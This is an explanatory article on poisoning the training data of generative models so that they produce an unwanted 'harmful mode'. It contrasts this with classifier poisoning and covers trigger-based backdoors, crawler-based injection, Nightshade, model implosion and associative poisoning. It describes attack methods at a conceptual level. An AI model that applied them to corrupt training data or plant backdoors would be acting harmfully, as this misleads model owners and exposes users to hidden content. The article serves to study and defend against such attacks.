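# Harmful mode poisoning of deep generative models and how it differs from ordinary data poisoning

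## What is a harmful mode poisoning attack?

In a harmful mode poisoning attack, an attacker corrupts a generative model's training data to make the model produce one kind of output its owner does not want, while the rest of its output stays normal. A generative model is one that produces new images, text or audio resembling its training examples. "Harmful mode poisoning" is not an established term. Researchers who study such attacks mostly call them data poisoning or backdoor attacks, but both terms also cover other kinds of attack.

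A workable definition uses probability distributions. The attacker makes the training distribution

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the clean data, Q is the harmful content, and ε (the poisoning rate) is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied or altered. The attacker wants the trained model to reproduce Q while it still reproduces P.

Suppose a publisher of children's books trains an image generator on 100,000 captioned pictures. Of these, 99,000 are drawings of animals and 1,000 are cigarette advertisements that someone slipped in, so ε is 1%. If the attack works, the generator draws animals as well as it would have otherwise, but it also produces cigarette advertisements.

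### Generative models, modes and training data

The definition treats a generative model as a probability distribution, a rule that fixes how likely each possible output is. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) formalizes this with a generator G that turns a list of random numbers Z, drawn from a fixed sampling distribution such as the bell curve, into an image G(Z). Training adjusts G until the images follow the same distribution as the training data. If three in ten training pictures show dogs, roughly three in ten generated pictures should too. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, also describes large text, image and video generators as learning the distribution of their training data. A language model produces text piece by piece, using probabilities to predict the next word or character.

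*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, a survey by Sun, Zhu and colleagues, expresses the idea as a chain of approximations: P_generated ≈ P_train ≈ P_real. Generated data should resemble the training data, which should resemble the real data that the developer meant to capture. Poisoning breaks the link between P_train and P_real. The training procedure can still run exactly as designed, and the better it works, the more faithfully the model reproduces the bad examples along with the good ones.

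A mode is a distinct kind of output to which the model gives noticeable probability. Zhang, Li and Farnia (2024), in *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models*, who are concerned with comparing models and not with attacks, give the notion a precise form. They write a distribution with k modes as a weighted sum,

P = ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + … + ωₖPₖ

in which each component Pᵢ is one mode, each ωᵢ is its frequency, and the frequencies add up to 1. The frequency is the mode weight: the probability that one sample from the model falls in that mode. The clean picture-book data might have weight 0.30 on dogs, 0.25 on cats and the remainder on other animals. Poisoning multiplies each of these weights by 1 − ε, here 0.99, so dogs fall from 30% to 29.7%, and a new mode of cigarette advertisements appears with weight 1%. Nobody would notice the missing dogs.

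The clean data may already contain some of the unwanted content. If that content has a small weight w in the clean data, its weight in the poisoned data is (1 − ε)w + ε, and the attack strengthens an existing mode instead of creating one. Rawat and colleagues consider both cases. They imagine a model of dinosaur cartoons that also produces offensive images, where the clean and unwanted distributions do not overlap, and a model of anonymised records that also produces records about identifiable people, where they do.

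Whether a mode is harmful depends on the owner's purposes, and the formula has no term for this. The same 1,000 advertisements would be good training data for a museum that wanted a model to generate vintage posters.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a data poisoning attack as one in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The definition comes from the part of NIST's taxonomy on predictive models, such as classifiers, but NIST adds that data poisoning applies to every kind of machine learning. Rawat and colleagues note that an attacker who adds p harmful samples to n clean ones should in theory get a generator whose output mixes harmful and clean samples in the proportions p/(p+n) and n/(p+n). The harmful share ε is then p/(p+n). An attacker who overwrites p of n existing samples gets ε = p/n and also removes those p clean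 examples from the training data.

The poisoning rate, which describes the training set, can differ from the mode weight, which describes the finished model, because real models copy their training distribution imperfectly. A poisoning rate of 1% could produce a mode weight above or below 1%, or no mode at all, and experiments are needed to find out which.

An attacker can get bad examples into a large training set without breaking into the developer's computers. Alt and colleagues point out that developers gather much of their data by crawling, the automatic and repeated collection of public web pages, sometimes without thorough checks. An attacker can publish new content for the crawler to find, or take over an existing site and replace its content just long enough for the crawler to copy it. Developers also process their data with other AI models before training, for instance to rewrite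 image captions, and an attacker who manipulates the captioning model poisons the data indirectly.

### Three routes to the planted mode

Once the harmful mode exists, the model can produce output from it by chance, in response to an ordinary prompt, or in response to a trigger. A single calculation covers all three cases, under the idealised assumption that the model has learned its training data exactly.

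The training data of a prompted image generator consist of pairs, each a caption and an image. Let p(c) be the share of clean pairs that carry caption c, and q(c) the share of the attacker's pairs that carry it. Bayes' rule then gives the attacker's share of all the training pairs with that caption:

εq(c) / [(1 − ε)p(c) + εq(c)]

A model that had learned the pairs perfectly would answer prompt c with harmful content at just this rate.

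Some generators take no prompt, so captions play no part and the planted mode appears by chance, with probability ε. The picture-book generator would produce a cigarette advertisement about once in every hundred images. The attacker does nothing after training, but cannot control when the advertisement appears or who sees it.

**By an ordinary prompt.** Now suppose the attacker gives all 1,000 advertisements the caption "a drawing of a badger", and the clean data contain 3,000 badger images with the same caption. A user who asks for a badger gets a cigarette advertisement 25% of the time (1,000 out of 4,000), while a user who asks for a cat still gets a cat. The poisoning rate over the whole collection is still 1%.

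*Nightshade* (2023) describes an attack of this kind on text-to-image models, in which the attacker picks a concept and ordinary prompts that mention it then produce false images. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives a commercial example: someone asks for a picture of a burger on a table, and the model systematically shows one chain's products. The calculation above is too favourable to the attacker in one respect, because it treats each caption as separate, whereas models generalise between related captions. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) found that poisoning can make harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat" yield unsafe images, but that the effect also spread to prompts the attacker had not targeted. In the picture-book case, people asking for otters might start to see cigarettes too.

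An attacker can tie the planted output to a **trigger**, which is an input pattern, word or noise pattern that brings it out. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Alt and colleagues similarly describe a backdoored model as one that gives a response the attacker chose beforehand when the input contains the trigger, and otherwise behaves as before. Suppose the attacker puts a nonsense word, "velquora", in the caption of every advertisement. No clean caption contains it, so p(c) is zero and the fraction equals 1, however small ε is. The model then produces an advertisement whenever the prompt contains the word, and never otherwise.

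A generator without prompts can also have a trigger. In the attacks of Rawat and colleagues, the trigger is a particular choice of the random numbers Z. They show that if the harmful images never occur in the clean data, ordinary output can stay perfectly clean only when ordinary sampling has zero probability of landing on the trigger. This condition is met when the numbers come from a continuous distribution such as the bell curve, because any one exact list of them has probability zero. The planted output then has a mode weight of zero under normal sampling, and it is a mode only of what the model produces once the trigger is present, which stretches the word somewhat.

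In trigger-free poisoning, the effect appears on ordinary inputs, either by chance or in response to an ordinary prompt. The border between a prompt and a trigger is not sharp, because a model can tie the planted images to "burger" in the same way as to a made-up word like "velquora". But users already type "burger" in their everyday prompts, so the harm reaches them without further action by the attacker.

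### What the attacker controls

In a data-only attack, the attacker can change training data but not the training procedure or the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Nightshade* assumes an attacker of this sort, who can add a small number of image-caption pairs with any content but has no other access to the process. The attacker also has an openly available text-to-image model. An ordinary internet user could meet these requirements. The victim may be training a model from scratch or updating an existing one with newly collected data.

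In a training-control attack, the attacker also changes the training procedure or the weights. Rawat and colleagues describe a supplier who trains a corrupted model, or tampers with a sound one, and uploads it to a public repository. They take this threat seriously because large models take so long to train that firms without the hardware or expertise use finished models from third parties. StyleGAN, a well-known generator of human faces, needed up to 40 days of GPU time. Someone who fine-tunes a public model on harmful data and redistributes it is also carrying out a training-control attack, because they run the training themselves, even though they corrupt the model through its data.

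The mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ describes an attack that changes only the training data. An attacker who controls training can pursue the same result by changing the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, so that it directly rewards the planted output. This is easier than relying on poisoned data alone, so an attack that succeeds with control of training is weak evidence that poisoned data would have been enough.

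Sources disagree about how much backdoor attacks depend on control over training. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, state that all existing backdoor attacks on generative models assume access to the training process or control over it, because they alter the loss function or need paired data. This seems too strong, since Alt and colleagues list backdoors among the things an attacker can hide in training data, particularly for language models. The claim fits attacks on unprompted image generators better.

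A backdoor also needs someone to supply the trigger after training. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. Rawat and colleagues also consider attackers who control only some of the random numbers, or who only know the seed the victim's software uses to generate them. They argue that even an attacker with no influence over inputs could do damage, since a compliance officer who learned that the model could produce illegal images would probably have it shut down at once.

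Some attacks give users the same experience without planting any mode. Many image services pass a user's request through a language model that adds detail before the image generator receives it. Alt and colleagues describe how an attacker could manipulate that language model to add a brand name to every request, which would make the brand appear in the pictures. This attack does not change the image generator's own distribution, so retraining the generator on clean data would not stop it.

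### The two aims

The attacker wants the planted mode to appear and nothing else to change visibly. Rawat and colleagues call these aims target fidelity and attack stealth, and Mohus and colleagues also use the terms fidelity and stealth.

For an attack to be stealthy, Rawat and colleagues require that ordinary samples follow the clean distribution P, with no harmful output among them. When P contains no harmful content, only an attack with a trigger can meet this standard. Without a trigger, users reach the harmful mode by chance, and each advertisement that appears is a departure from P. A sensible, looser requirement for trigger-free poisoning is that the samples follow P once the harmful ones are removed. Trigger-free attacks also involve a tradeoff between frequency and stealth, because a higher ε makes the harmful mode appear more often and therefore makes it easier to spot.

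Mohus and colleagues say there is no standard way to measure stealth, and they propose a rough ranking based on what a simple detector would have to know about the clean dataset. Some attacks change the number of samples, and the detector can expose them if it has the dataset's original size. Others change how often a single feature occurs, and the detector needs a list of feature frequencies to expose them. Attacks that change only how often two features occur together are harder still to detect. The cigarette advertisements rank low in stealth, because adding them changes the size of the collection, and swapping them in for existing drawings changes how often cigarettes appear. But the detector needs trustworthy figures for the clean data, and a developer who scrapes pictures from the web usually has no clean copy from which to compute them.

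## How does it differ from ordinary data poisoning?

Ordinary data poisoning makes a classifier give wrong answers, while harmful mode poisoning makes a generator produce content its owner does not want. A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Much of the theory of poisoning comes from work on classifiers. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, trace the first practical attacks to spam filters and anomaly detectors.

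### Poisoning a classifier

Suppose the children's publisher also owns a classifier that labels drawings by animal. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on such models by the attacker's goal. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to make more mistakes overall. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker relabels some badgers as otters, some otters as foxes and so on, until the classifier is unreliable for every animal.

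In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to get chosen items wrong, for example by labelling one particular drawing of a badger "otter". This doesn't require wrong labels in the training data. In a method called feature collision, the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled drawings of otters until the classifier's internal representation of them nearly matches its representation of the chosen badger. A classifier that trains on these drawings then labels that badger "otter". An attack is called clean-label if every label looks right to a person, and dirty-label if some labels are visibly wrong.

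Classifiers can also have backdoors. The attacker might add training drawings that have a small yellow star in the corner and are all labelled "otter", so that the trained classifier labels any drawing with a star "otter" and classifies other drawings normally.

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, examples they kept back from training. Label flipping lowers overall performance, while backdoors preserve accuracy on clean inputs (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). Narrowly targeted attacks are also hard to detect from held-out accuracy. If the attacker changes the answer on one drawing in a test set of 10,000, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points.

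### The attacker's optimisation problem

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible has to predict how training will respond to each choice of poison. Researchers write this as a two-level problem:

choose D_p to maximise L(V; θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ D_p; θ)

Here D is the clean training data, D_p is the poison, θ is the model's weights, and L measures the model's error on a set of examples. The inner level is the victim's training run, which finds the weights θ* with the lowest error on the clean and poisoned data together. The outer level is the attacker's search for the poison that makes the resulting model do worst on V, a set of examples the attacker cares about. For an untargeted attack, V would cover a broad range of ordinary inputs. For a targeted attack, V would hold only the chosen items, and the attacker would instead minimise L, which would measure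 how far the model is from the answer the attacker wants.

A toy spam filter illustrates both levels. The filter gives each email a score and sets its boundary halfway between the average scores of legitimate emails and spam in its training data. Ninety legitimate emails average 2 and the spam averages 8, so the boundary is 5. The attacker adds ten emails with a score of 20 and labels them legitimate. The legitimate average rises to (90 × 2 + 10 × 20)/100 = 3.8 and the boundary to 5.9, so spam that scores between 5 and 5.9 now gets through. Computing the averages is the inner problem, and choosing the number 20 is the outer one. The attacker uses the ten emails only to move the boundary, so they don't have to advertise anything and nobody needs to read them.

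Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that if the attacker's optimization problem has no penalty for being conspicuous, the best poison tends to consist of outliers, which are very easy to spot and can be removed by a data filter. Finding the best poison also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker must work out how training would respond to each change in the poison. Methods available in 2019 worked poorly on deep networks trained on many examples.

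One poisoning method trains a generative model to make the poison, but its target is still a classifier. Training rewards the generator for raising the classifier's error and for stealth, which means producing examples that a second network can't tell from genuine data. In a test with two overlapping clouds of 500 points each, the poison exactly copied its own class when only stealth counted. As the weight on stealth fell, the poison moved towards the region where the clouds overlap and the classifier is weakest.

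An attacker who wants to plant a mode has a much easier outer problem, at least in theory. Many generative models are trained by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the training data most probable. If the model is flexible enough, the best solution is to reproduce the training distribution. An attacker who wants the output to follow (1 − ε)P + εQ can therefore supply samples of Q in the right proportion. The basic attack does not require optimising these samples, though some attackers do so to hide them or to need fewer of them.

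### Point by point

| | Ordinary poisoning of a classifier | Harmful mode poisoning of a generator |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The decision on some inputs | The share of probability that falls on one kind of output |
| What counts as success | More errors overall, or a chosen error on chosen items or on inputs with a trigger | The model produces the harmful content and its other output stays normal |
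| Does accuracy on held-out clean data reveal it? | Usually, if the attack is untargeted; hardly or not at all, if it is targeted or a backdoor | No, because clean data do not test how often the model produces harmful content |
| Must the poison contain the unwanted content? | No, because the harm is a wrong label and harmless examples can cause it | Yes, at least in the form in which the model encodes it |

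The entry on probability describes the ideal case. Rawat and colleagues, who derived the expected shares of harmful and clean output, call this plain form of poisoning a naive attack. In their experiments, they struggled to make the harmful content appear reliably while keeping ordinary output clean.

Generators have no classification accuracy, but a developer can measure the probability a model assigns to held-out clean examples. In the picture-book generator, poisoning multiplies the probability of each clean drawing by 0.99, so the average log-probability of the held-out drawings falls by ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. A developer would be unlikely to notice this drop among the ordinary differences between training runs.

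Clean-label attacks are the reason for the qualification in the last row. An attacker can slightly alter a photograph of a bird so that it still looks like a bird, but the generator's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, represents it much like a chandelier. The encoded data then contains the unwanted content, but a person who looks through the pictures will not see it.

### Model implosion

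Some attacks on generators change the output without planting a mode. One was first seen as a side effect of the attack in *Nightshade*, which makes prompts for one concept yield images of another. *Nightshade* found that poisoning many unrelated concepts in the same model also damaged the output for prompts that nobody had targeted. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, which they call model implosion, in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

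Ding and colleagues worked with latent diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. The prompt guides this process through cross-attention, the part of the network that links words to regions of the picture. To poison a single concept in a preliminary experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available text-to-image model, on 20,000 text-image pairs, 200 of which linked the word "bird" to the visual features of a chandelier. The model then drew a chandelier when they asked for a bird. When they poisoned "fish" instead, the model still drew birds correctly.

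For the main experiments, they drew the concepts to poison from the 500 most frequent nouns in the captions of a large image collection, and gave each a random target. Each poisoned concept got 40 bad examples in a fine-tuning set of 50,000. They call this a weak attack, and for any one concept it is, but 500 concepts add up to 20,000 bad examples, or 40% of the data. They then prompted each model with 1,000 common nouns, made five images per noun, and counted an image as usable if its automatic scores for matching the prompt and for visual quality each passed a threshold. The table gives the percentage of usable images.

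| Poisoned concepts (share of data) | SD 1.5, dirty-label | SD 1.5, clean-label | SD 2.1, dirty-label | SDXL, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 88.4 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 87.7 |
| 100 (8%) | 57.6 | 66.3 | 18.1 | 49.5 |
| 250 (20%) | 41.6 | 55.2 | 17.0 | 45.6 |
| 500 (40%) | 35.6 | 47.3 | 11.6 | 38.4 |

SD 2.1 and SDXL are later versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of usable images also fell for models trained from scratch, from 72.8% to 47.8% with 500 poisoned concepts.

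Poisoning 500 concepts in SD 1.5 with the dirty-label method damaged unattacked concepts about as much as attacked ones. Images matched their prompt 37.4% of the time for poisoned nouns and 34.0% for unpoisoned ones, compared with 90% for the clean model.

Ding and colleagues explain the damage with a quantity they call alignment difficulty. For a training set T of N image-caption pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), it is

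AD(T) = (α/N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) Σᵢ,ₖ |D_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − D_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|

The first term averages the distance between each image and its own caption, so it grows when captions don't fit their images. The second compares every pair of examples and grows when two images are alike but their captions are not, or the reverse. All distances run from 0 to 1 and come from CLIP, a separate model that places images and text in a common space. The weight α is 0.8, so the first term counts more.

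Poisoning one concept barely changes this difficulty. If bad examples make up a share ρ of the data, the first term can rise by at most αρ, which is 0.008 for a share of 1%, and the second term changes even less. The model can therefore learn the poisoned data about as well as clean data, so it learns the false association accurately. But when 500 concepts were poisoned by the dirty-label method, the difficulty rose from 0.441 to 0.592. Ding and colleagues conjecture that beyond some point the model cannot keep so many conflicting associations separate and instead learns weighted averages of the training images paired with each word. An average of a bird, a chandelier and a hat in the model's internal representation may not correspond to any picture. Cross-attention maps from imploded models do look like scattered noise.

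This account is plausible but only partly proved. Their theorem shows that if clean concepts are well separated, poisoned data exist for which difficulty rises with the number of concepts. The step from high difficulty to implosion is a conjecture, and they cannot say at what value a model implodes. Their figures also show that difficulty alone doesn't determine the damage. With 100 concepts poisoned by the dirty-label method, difficulty was 0.470 and 57.6% of images were usable. With 500 poisoned by the clean-label method, difficulty was slightly lower, at 0.465, but only 47.3% were usable. One possible reason is that clean-label poison is designed to fool the generator's own image encoder, and CLIP may not capture the full effect.

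Implosion does not plant a mode in the strict sense, because the attacker gains no particular kind of output and the rest of the output does not stay normal. The poison images showed recognisable objects, but the imploded model produced things that were not in any training data. Many of the bad images from SD 2.1 were single blocks of colour. One could call these a mode because they are distinct and frequent, but no attacker planted them. In the mixture formula's terms, implosion can happen when the model fails to learn (1 − ε)P + εQ and instead learns some blur of P and Q.

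Implosion counts as success in an untargeted attack but as failure in mode poisoning, where the attacker wants the model to produce planted output. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) treats implosion as an instability to avoid when injecting backdoors for many concepts into one model, and explores ways to inject them without reducing the quality of clean images.

### Associative poisoning

Implosion ruins the output so badly that any user would notice. In November 2025, Mohus and colleagues described an attack they call associative poisoning, which instead leaves every image looking normal and changes only how often two features appear together.

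Two features that an image either has or lacks can combine in four ways, and the frequencies of these combinations add up to 1. The attacker picks an amount x, adds it to the frequencies of "both" and "neither", and subtracts it from the frequencies of the two combinations with only one feature. Each feature's own frequency stays the same. The following example uses the features "male" and "high cheekbones" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, with x at its largest possible value of 0.29.

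| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male, high cheekbones | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Male, no high cheekbones | 0.29 | 0 |
| Not male, high cheekbones | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Not male, no high cheekbones | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| All male | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| All with high cheekbones | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The attacker can replace some photographs with other genuine ones, without editing any. In theory, the attacker could replace up to 70,170 of 121,599 training images, or 58%. Mohus and colleagues took their replacements from images they had held out, which they say caps realistic replacement at 20% of the whole dataset.

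The researchers measured association with Matthews correlation, which is 0 for independent features, 1 when two features always occur together and −1 when exactly one is always present. They trained two image generators, Diffusion StyleGAN and the diffusion model DDPM-IP, on 64 × 64 images, with ten clean and ten poisoned models for each set-up. Automatic classifiers then labelled the features in the generated images. The correlation between cheekbones and maleness rose from −0.135 in clean models to 0.440 in poisoned ones for Diffusion StyleGAN, and from −0.063 to 0.161 for DDPM-IP. For a slightly open mouth and lipstick, it rose from 0.131 to 0.483 in Diffusion StyleGAN and from 0.018 to 0.201 in DDPM-IP. Diffusion StyleGAN also learned a false link between vanilla extract and baking soda from food photographs in the Recipe1M dataset, where the correlation rose from 0.000 to 0.275. The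 correlation between olive oil and eggs hardly changed, going from −0.143 to −0.117. All six changes were statistically significant.

In a further test, the attacker controlled between 5% and 30% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. The effect on open mouths and lipstick was significant at 10% and above, but not at 5%. Mohus and colleagues also tested continuous features, using the average amounts of red, green and blue in each image, and the attack was less reliable on these. Only one of six such attacks on Diffusion StyleGAN had a significant effect on the association, and an attack meant to strengthen the link between green and blue in DDPM-IP weakened it.

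The evidence that the attack is stealthy is mostly good. The frequencies of single features did not differ significantly between clean and poisoned models in any of the six main comparisons. The evidence on image quality is less clear. Mohus and colleagues report that the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score that compares generated and real images by the mean and covariance of their features, stayed comparable. But their own tests found significant differences in three of the six comparisons, with the poisoned models scoring worse in two and better in one. They reply that a real victim would have no clean models for comparison. This is fair, but it makes the claim of stealth depend on the victim having no clean models rather than on the images being the same.

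This attack differs from mode poisoning because it introduces no new kind of output, and the owner would have no objection to any single image. It changes the weights of four kinds of image, raising the share of men with high cheekbones from 13% to 42%. That could be called strengthening a harmful mode if the publisher had some reason to object to such images. The clean data also don't shrink evenly, as they do in the mixture formula, because the attack removes images only from the two combinations the attacker wants to suppress. At the maximum, no men without high cheekbones remain in the training data, so the attack removes an existing mode. The harm lies in a statistical pattern across many images, and matters most to someone who uses them as data. Mohus and colleagues give the example of an attack that associates a medical diagnosis with one gender.

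### Is the difference only one of degree?

A sceptic could say that the two kinds of poisoning differ only in degree. A prompted generator, like a classifier, maps inputs to outputs, and teaching it that chandeliers are birds is a form of mislabelling. Classifiers can also have backdoors that leave their other behaviour intact, so stealth isn't unique to mode poisoning. Bayes' rule gives the attacker's share in both cases, although a classifier estimates the probability of each label given a picture and a prompted generator estimates the probability of each picture given a caption.

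The objection holds for attacks with a trigger, because the attacker supplies all the matching examples whether the model outputs labels or pictures. Without a trigger, a classifier and a generator use their probabilities differently. In the earlier badger example, the generator produced a cigarette advertisement for a quarter of the prompts. A classifier trained on 4,000 similar drawings of badgers, with 1,000 of them labelled "otter", would assign "otter" a probability of 25% if it learned the data exactly. But a classifier normally outputs only the most probable label, so it would still label every badger correctly. The attacker achieves nothing until more than half the labels are wrong, and then the classifier gets every badger wrong. A generator that samples has no such threshold, and even 100 advertisements among 3,100 images would appear about 3% of the time. This difference depends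 on how the owner runs the model, since a language model that always picks its most probable next word behaves like the classifier in this respect.

The other remaining difference is in what the model can output. A poisoned classifier can still only output labels from the list its owner fixed in advance, so "otter" is a valid label even though it is wrong for this drawing. A poisoned generator for children's books can produce a cigarette advertisement, which is wrong for such a book whatever the prompt was. It could hardly have learned to make one if the training data had contained nothing like it.

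Some attacks on generative models resemble ordinary data poisoning. When a poisoned model draws a chandelier in response to "bird", its owner has no objection to the chandelier itself. Only the pairing is wrong, as in a misclassification. A defender screening the training data can find unwanted images such as cigarette advertisements by searching the images alone, unless the attacker has disguised them, but has to check each image against its caption to find chandeliers captioned as birds.

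## Why would a model learn an output that is rare in its training data?

Training pushes most generative models to give high probability to every example in their data, including harmful ones. But a rare mode contributes little to the overall training objective, so whether a model learns it also depends on the type of model, the length of training, how often the examples repeat, and their captions.

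### The likelihood argument

Write M for the poisoned mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ and m for the model's own distribution. Maximum likelihood training minimises the average of −ln m(x) over the training examples x. With plenty of data, this average splits into two parts:

average loss = H(M) + KL(M‖m)

H(M), the entropy of the data, doesn't depend on the model, so training can't change it. KL(M‖m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the data. It is never negative and is zero only when m and M are the same. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore reproduces the whole mixture, including the advertisements. A generator that drew only animals would suit the publisher of children's books better, but it would have a higher loss.

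Li and Malik (2018) make the same point about individual examples in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of the probabilities the model gives each example, so a very low probability for any one example greatly lowers the product.

How much does it cost a model to under-learn the mode? Suppose that only 100 of the publisher's 100,000 pictures are cigarette advertisements, so ε is 0.001. The generator has learned to draw both kinds of picture perfectly, but gives the advertisements a mode weight δ of 0.0001, a tenth of their share. If P and Q don't overlap, the divergence depends only on the weights:

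KL(M‖m) = ε ln(ε/δ) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − δ))

The first term is 0.0023. The second is −0.0009, because the model gives the animal drawings slightly more probability than their share. The total is about 0.0014 nats per example (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

That penalty is real but very small. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives an example of how weakly likelihood constrains the weight a model gives each mode. Replacing 99% of a good image model's output with noise lowers its log-likelihood by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image, while the gap between two ordinary models of 32 × 32 images can be thousands of nats.

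Likelihood training penalizes a model much more for failing to represent a kind of image than for getting its frequency wrong. If a generator had never learned what advertisements look like, and gave each one a log-probability 1,000 nats lower than a good model would, its average loss would rise by 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 nat per example. That is about 700 times the increase from getting their frequency wrong. A model would therefore probably learn what advertisements look like fairly early, and their correct frequency later or never.

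A model with little spare capacity may not learn the advertisements even if doing so would lower its loss by 1 nat, since it could lower its loss just as much by representing every animal drawing 1 nat better. Training time also matters. If each training step uses 100 pictures, only about one step in ten includes an advertisement. A short run might include a few dozen advertisements, while 50 passes over the data would include 5,000, counting repeats.

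### Why GANs can drop a small mode

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks without computing likelihoods. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from training images, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, explains that if both networks have enough capacity, the generator reproduces the training distribution at equilibrium. In that ideal case, a GAN would learn the harmful mode too.

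GANs often omit parts of the training distribution, a failure called mode dropping. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) describes it as one of the biggest challenges for GANs. GANs are most likely to drop rare modes. *Inclusive GAN* (2020) attributes this to an asymmetry in training, which draws each generated image towards some mode but doesn't ensure that each mode gets a generated image.

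Another explanation is that GANs may minimise a different divergence. Li and Malik discuss a result that the most common version of the GAN objective, under idealised assumptions, minimises KL(m‖M) minus a bounded quantity. This reverse divergence averages over the model's output instead of the training data. It heavily penalises images unlike any in the data, but only mildly penalises a model that leaves some of the data out. For the 100 advertisements, the costs in nats per example are:

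| Weight the model gives the mode | Maximum likelihood, KL(M‖m) | Reverse divergence, KL(m‖M) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0059 | 0.0010 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.0010 |

Under the reverse divergence, a generator could drop the advertisements completely for 0.001 nats.

The choice of objective matters most when the model isn't flexible enough to fit all the data. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data with several modes. Maximum likelihood gave a broad fit that covered all the data and much of the empty space around it. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the GAN objective, gave a distribution that fitted one mode well and ignored the rest.

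This explanation of mode dropping is incomplete. Li and Malik warn that the results about divergences assume access to the true data distribution during training, but in practice only a finite sample is available. They also mention a separate cause, that a discriminator of limited size can't in general detect missing modes.

GANs do not always drop rare modes. *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports that a GAN trained on CelebA photographs still generated men when only 2% of the training images showed men. However, this GAN used a method that discards training samples far from the bulk of the data. The same method might well have discarded cigarette advertisements from a set of badger drawings, because the advertisements differ from the drawings much more than photographs of men differ from photographs of women. Mode dropping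 may partly explain why Rawat and colleagues struggled to plant harmful content in GANs through poisoned data alone.

### Why diffusion models can get the weight wrong

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, learn the score of the data. The score is the gradient of the log-density, the direction in which a small change to an image would most increase its probability. It contains little information about mode weights, the share of the data that belongs to each mode.

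*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that a component's weight in a mixture doesn't affect the score where the components don't overlap. In a region where only Q has any probability, the log-density of the mixture is ln ε + ln Q(x). The gradient of the constant ln ε is zero, so the score is the same whether advertisements make up 0.1% of the data or 90%. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) had already observed that reweighting fully separate components doesn't change how well a model fits under score matching, which fits a model to the data by comparing scores.

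This problem is known as the blindness of score matching. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with two mixtures of the same bell curves, which are centred at −5 and 5 and each have a standard deviation of 1. One mixture gives the curves weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other swaps the weights. The mixtures look very different, but their scores differ only near zero, where there is almost no data. Maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem, because once P and Q stop overlapping, the distance between them doesn't appear in its formula.

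Diffusion models partly avoid it by learning scores at many levels of noise. Heavy noise blurs the modes until they overlap, and the score in the overlap does depend on their weights. Song and Ermon used exact scores to sample from a mixture with weights of one fifth and four fifths. Using only the scores of the clean data produced samples in the wrong proportions, but starting with heavy noise and gradually reducing it produced the right ones.

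*Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) studies when diffusion models learn accurate mode weights. It defines a sensitivity index, the smallest ratio of the diffusion loss to the squared error in the mode weight. If the index is high, a model with a low loss must have nearly the right weights. A diffusion model trained on handwritten digits, 40% ones and 60% eights, generated the right share of ones to within a relative error of 1%. With a noise schedule that cut the index tenfold, the error rose to 31%, although the digits looked about as good. This suggests that a developer who changes the schedule to generate images faster could change how often a planted mode appears, without retraining the model or noticing any loss of quality.

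It is less clear what happens to very small modes. Dennehy and colleagues prove that the index is always above zero for two bell-shaped modes, and conclude that a well-trained model gets even extreme weights right. But their lower bound contains the factor exp(−(k² + k)/4), where k grows as the weights become more extreme. For a true weight of 0.001 and candidate weights down to 0.0001, k is about 16 and the factor is about 10⁻³⁰, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing. Their numerical estimates are more encouraging, since the index was lowest when the two modes were equal in size. But their main tests of generated samples used weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so those tests are weak evidence about a mode with a weight of 0.001.

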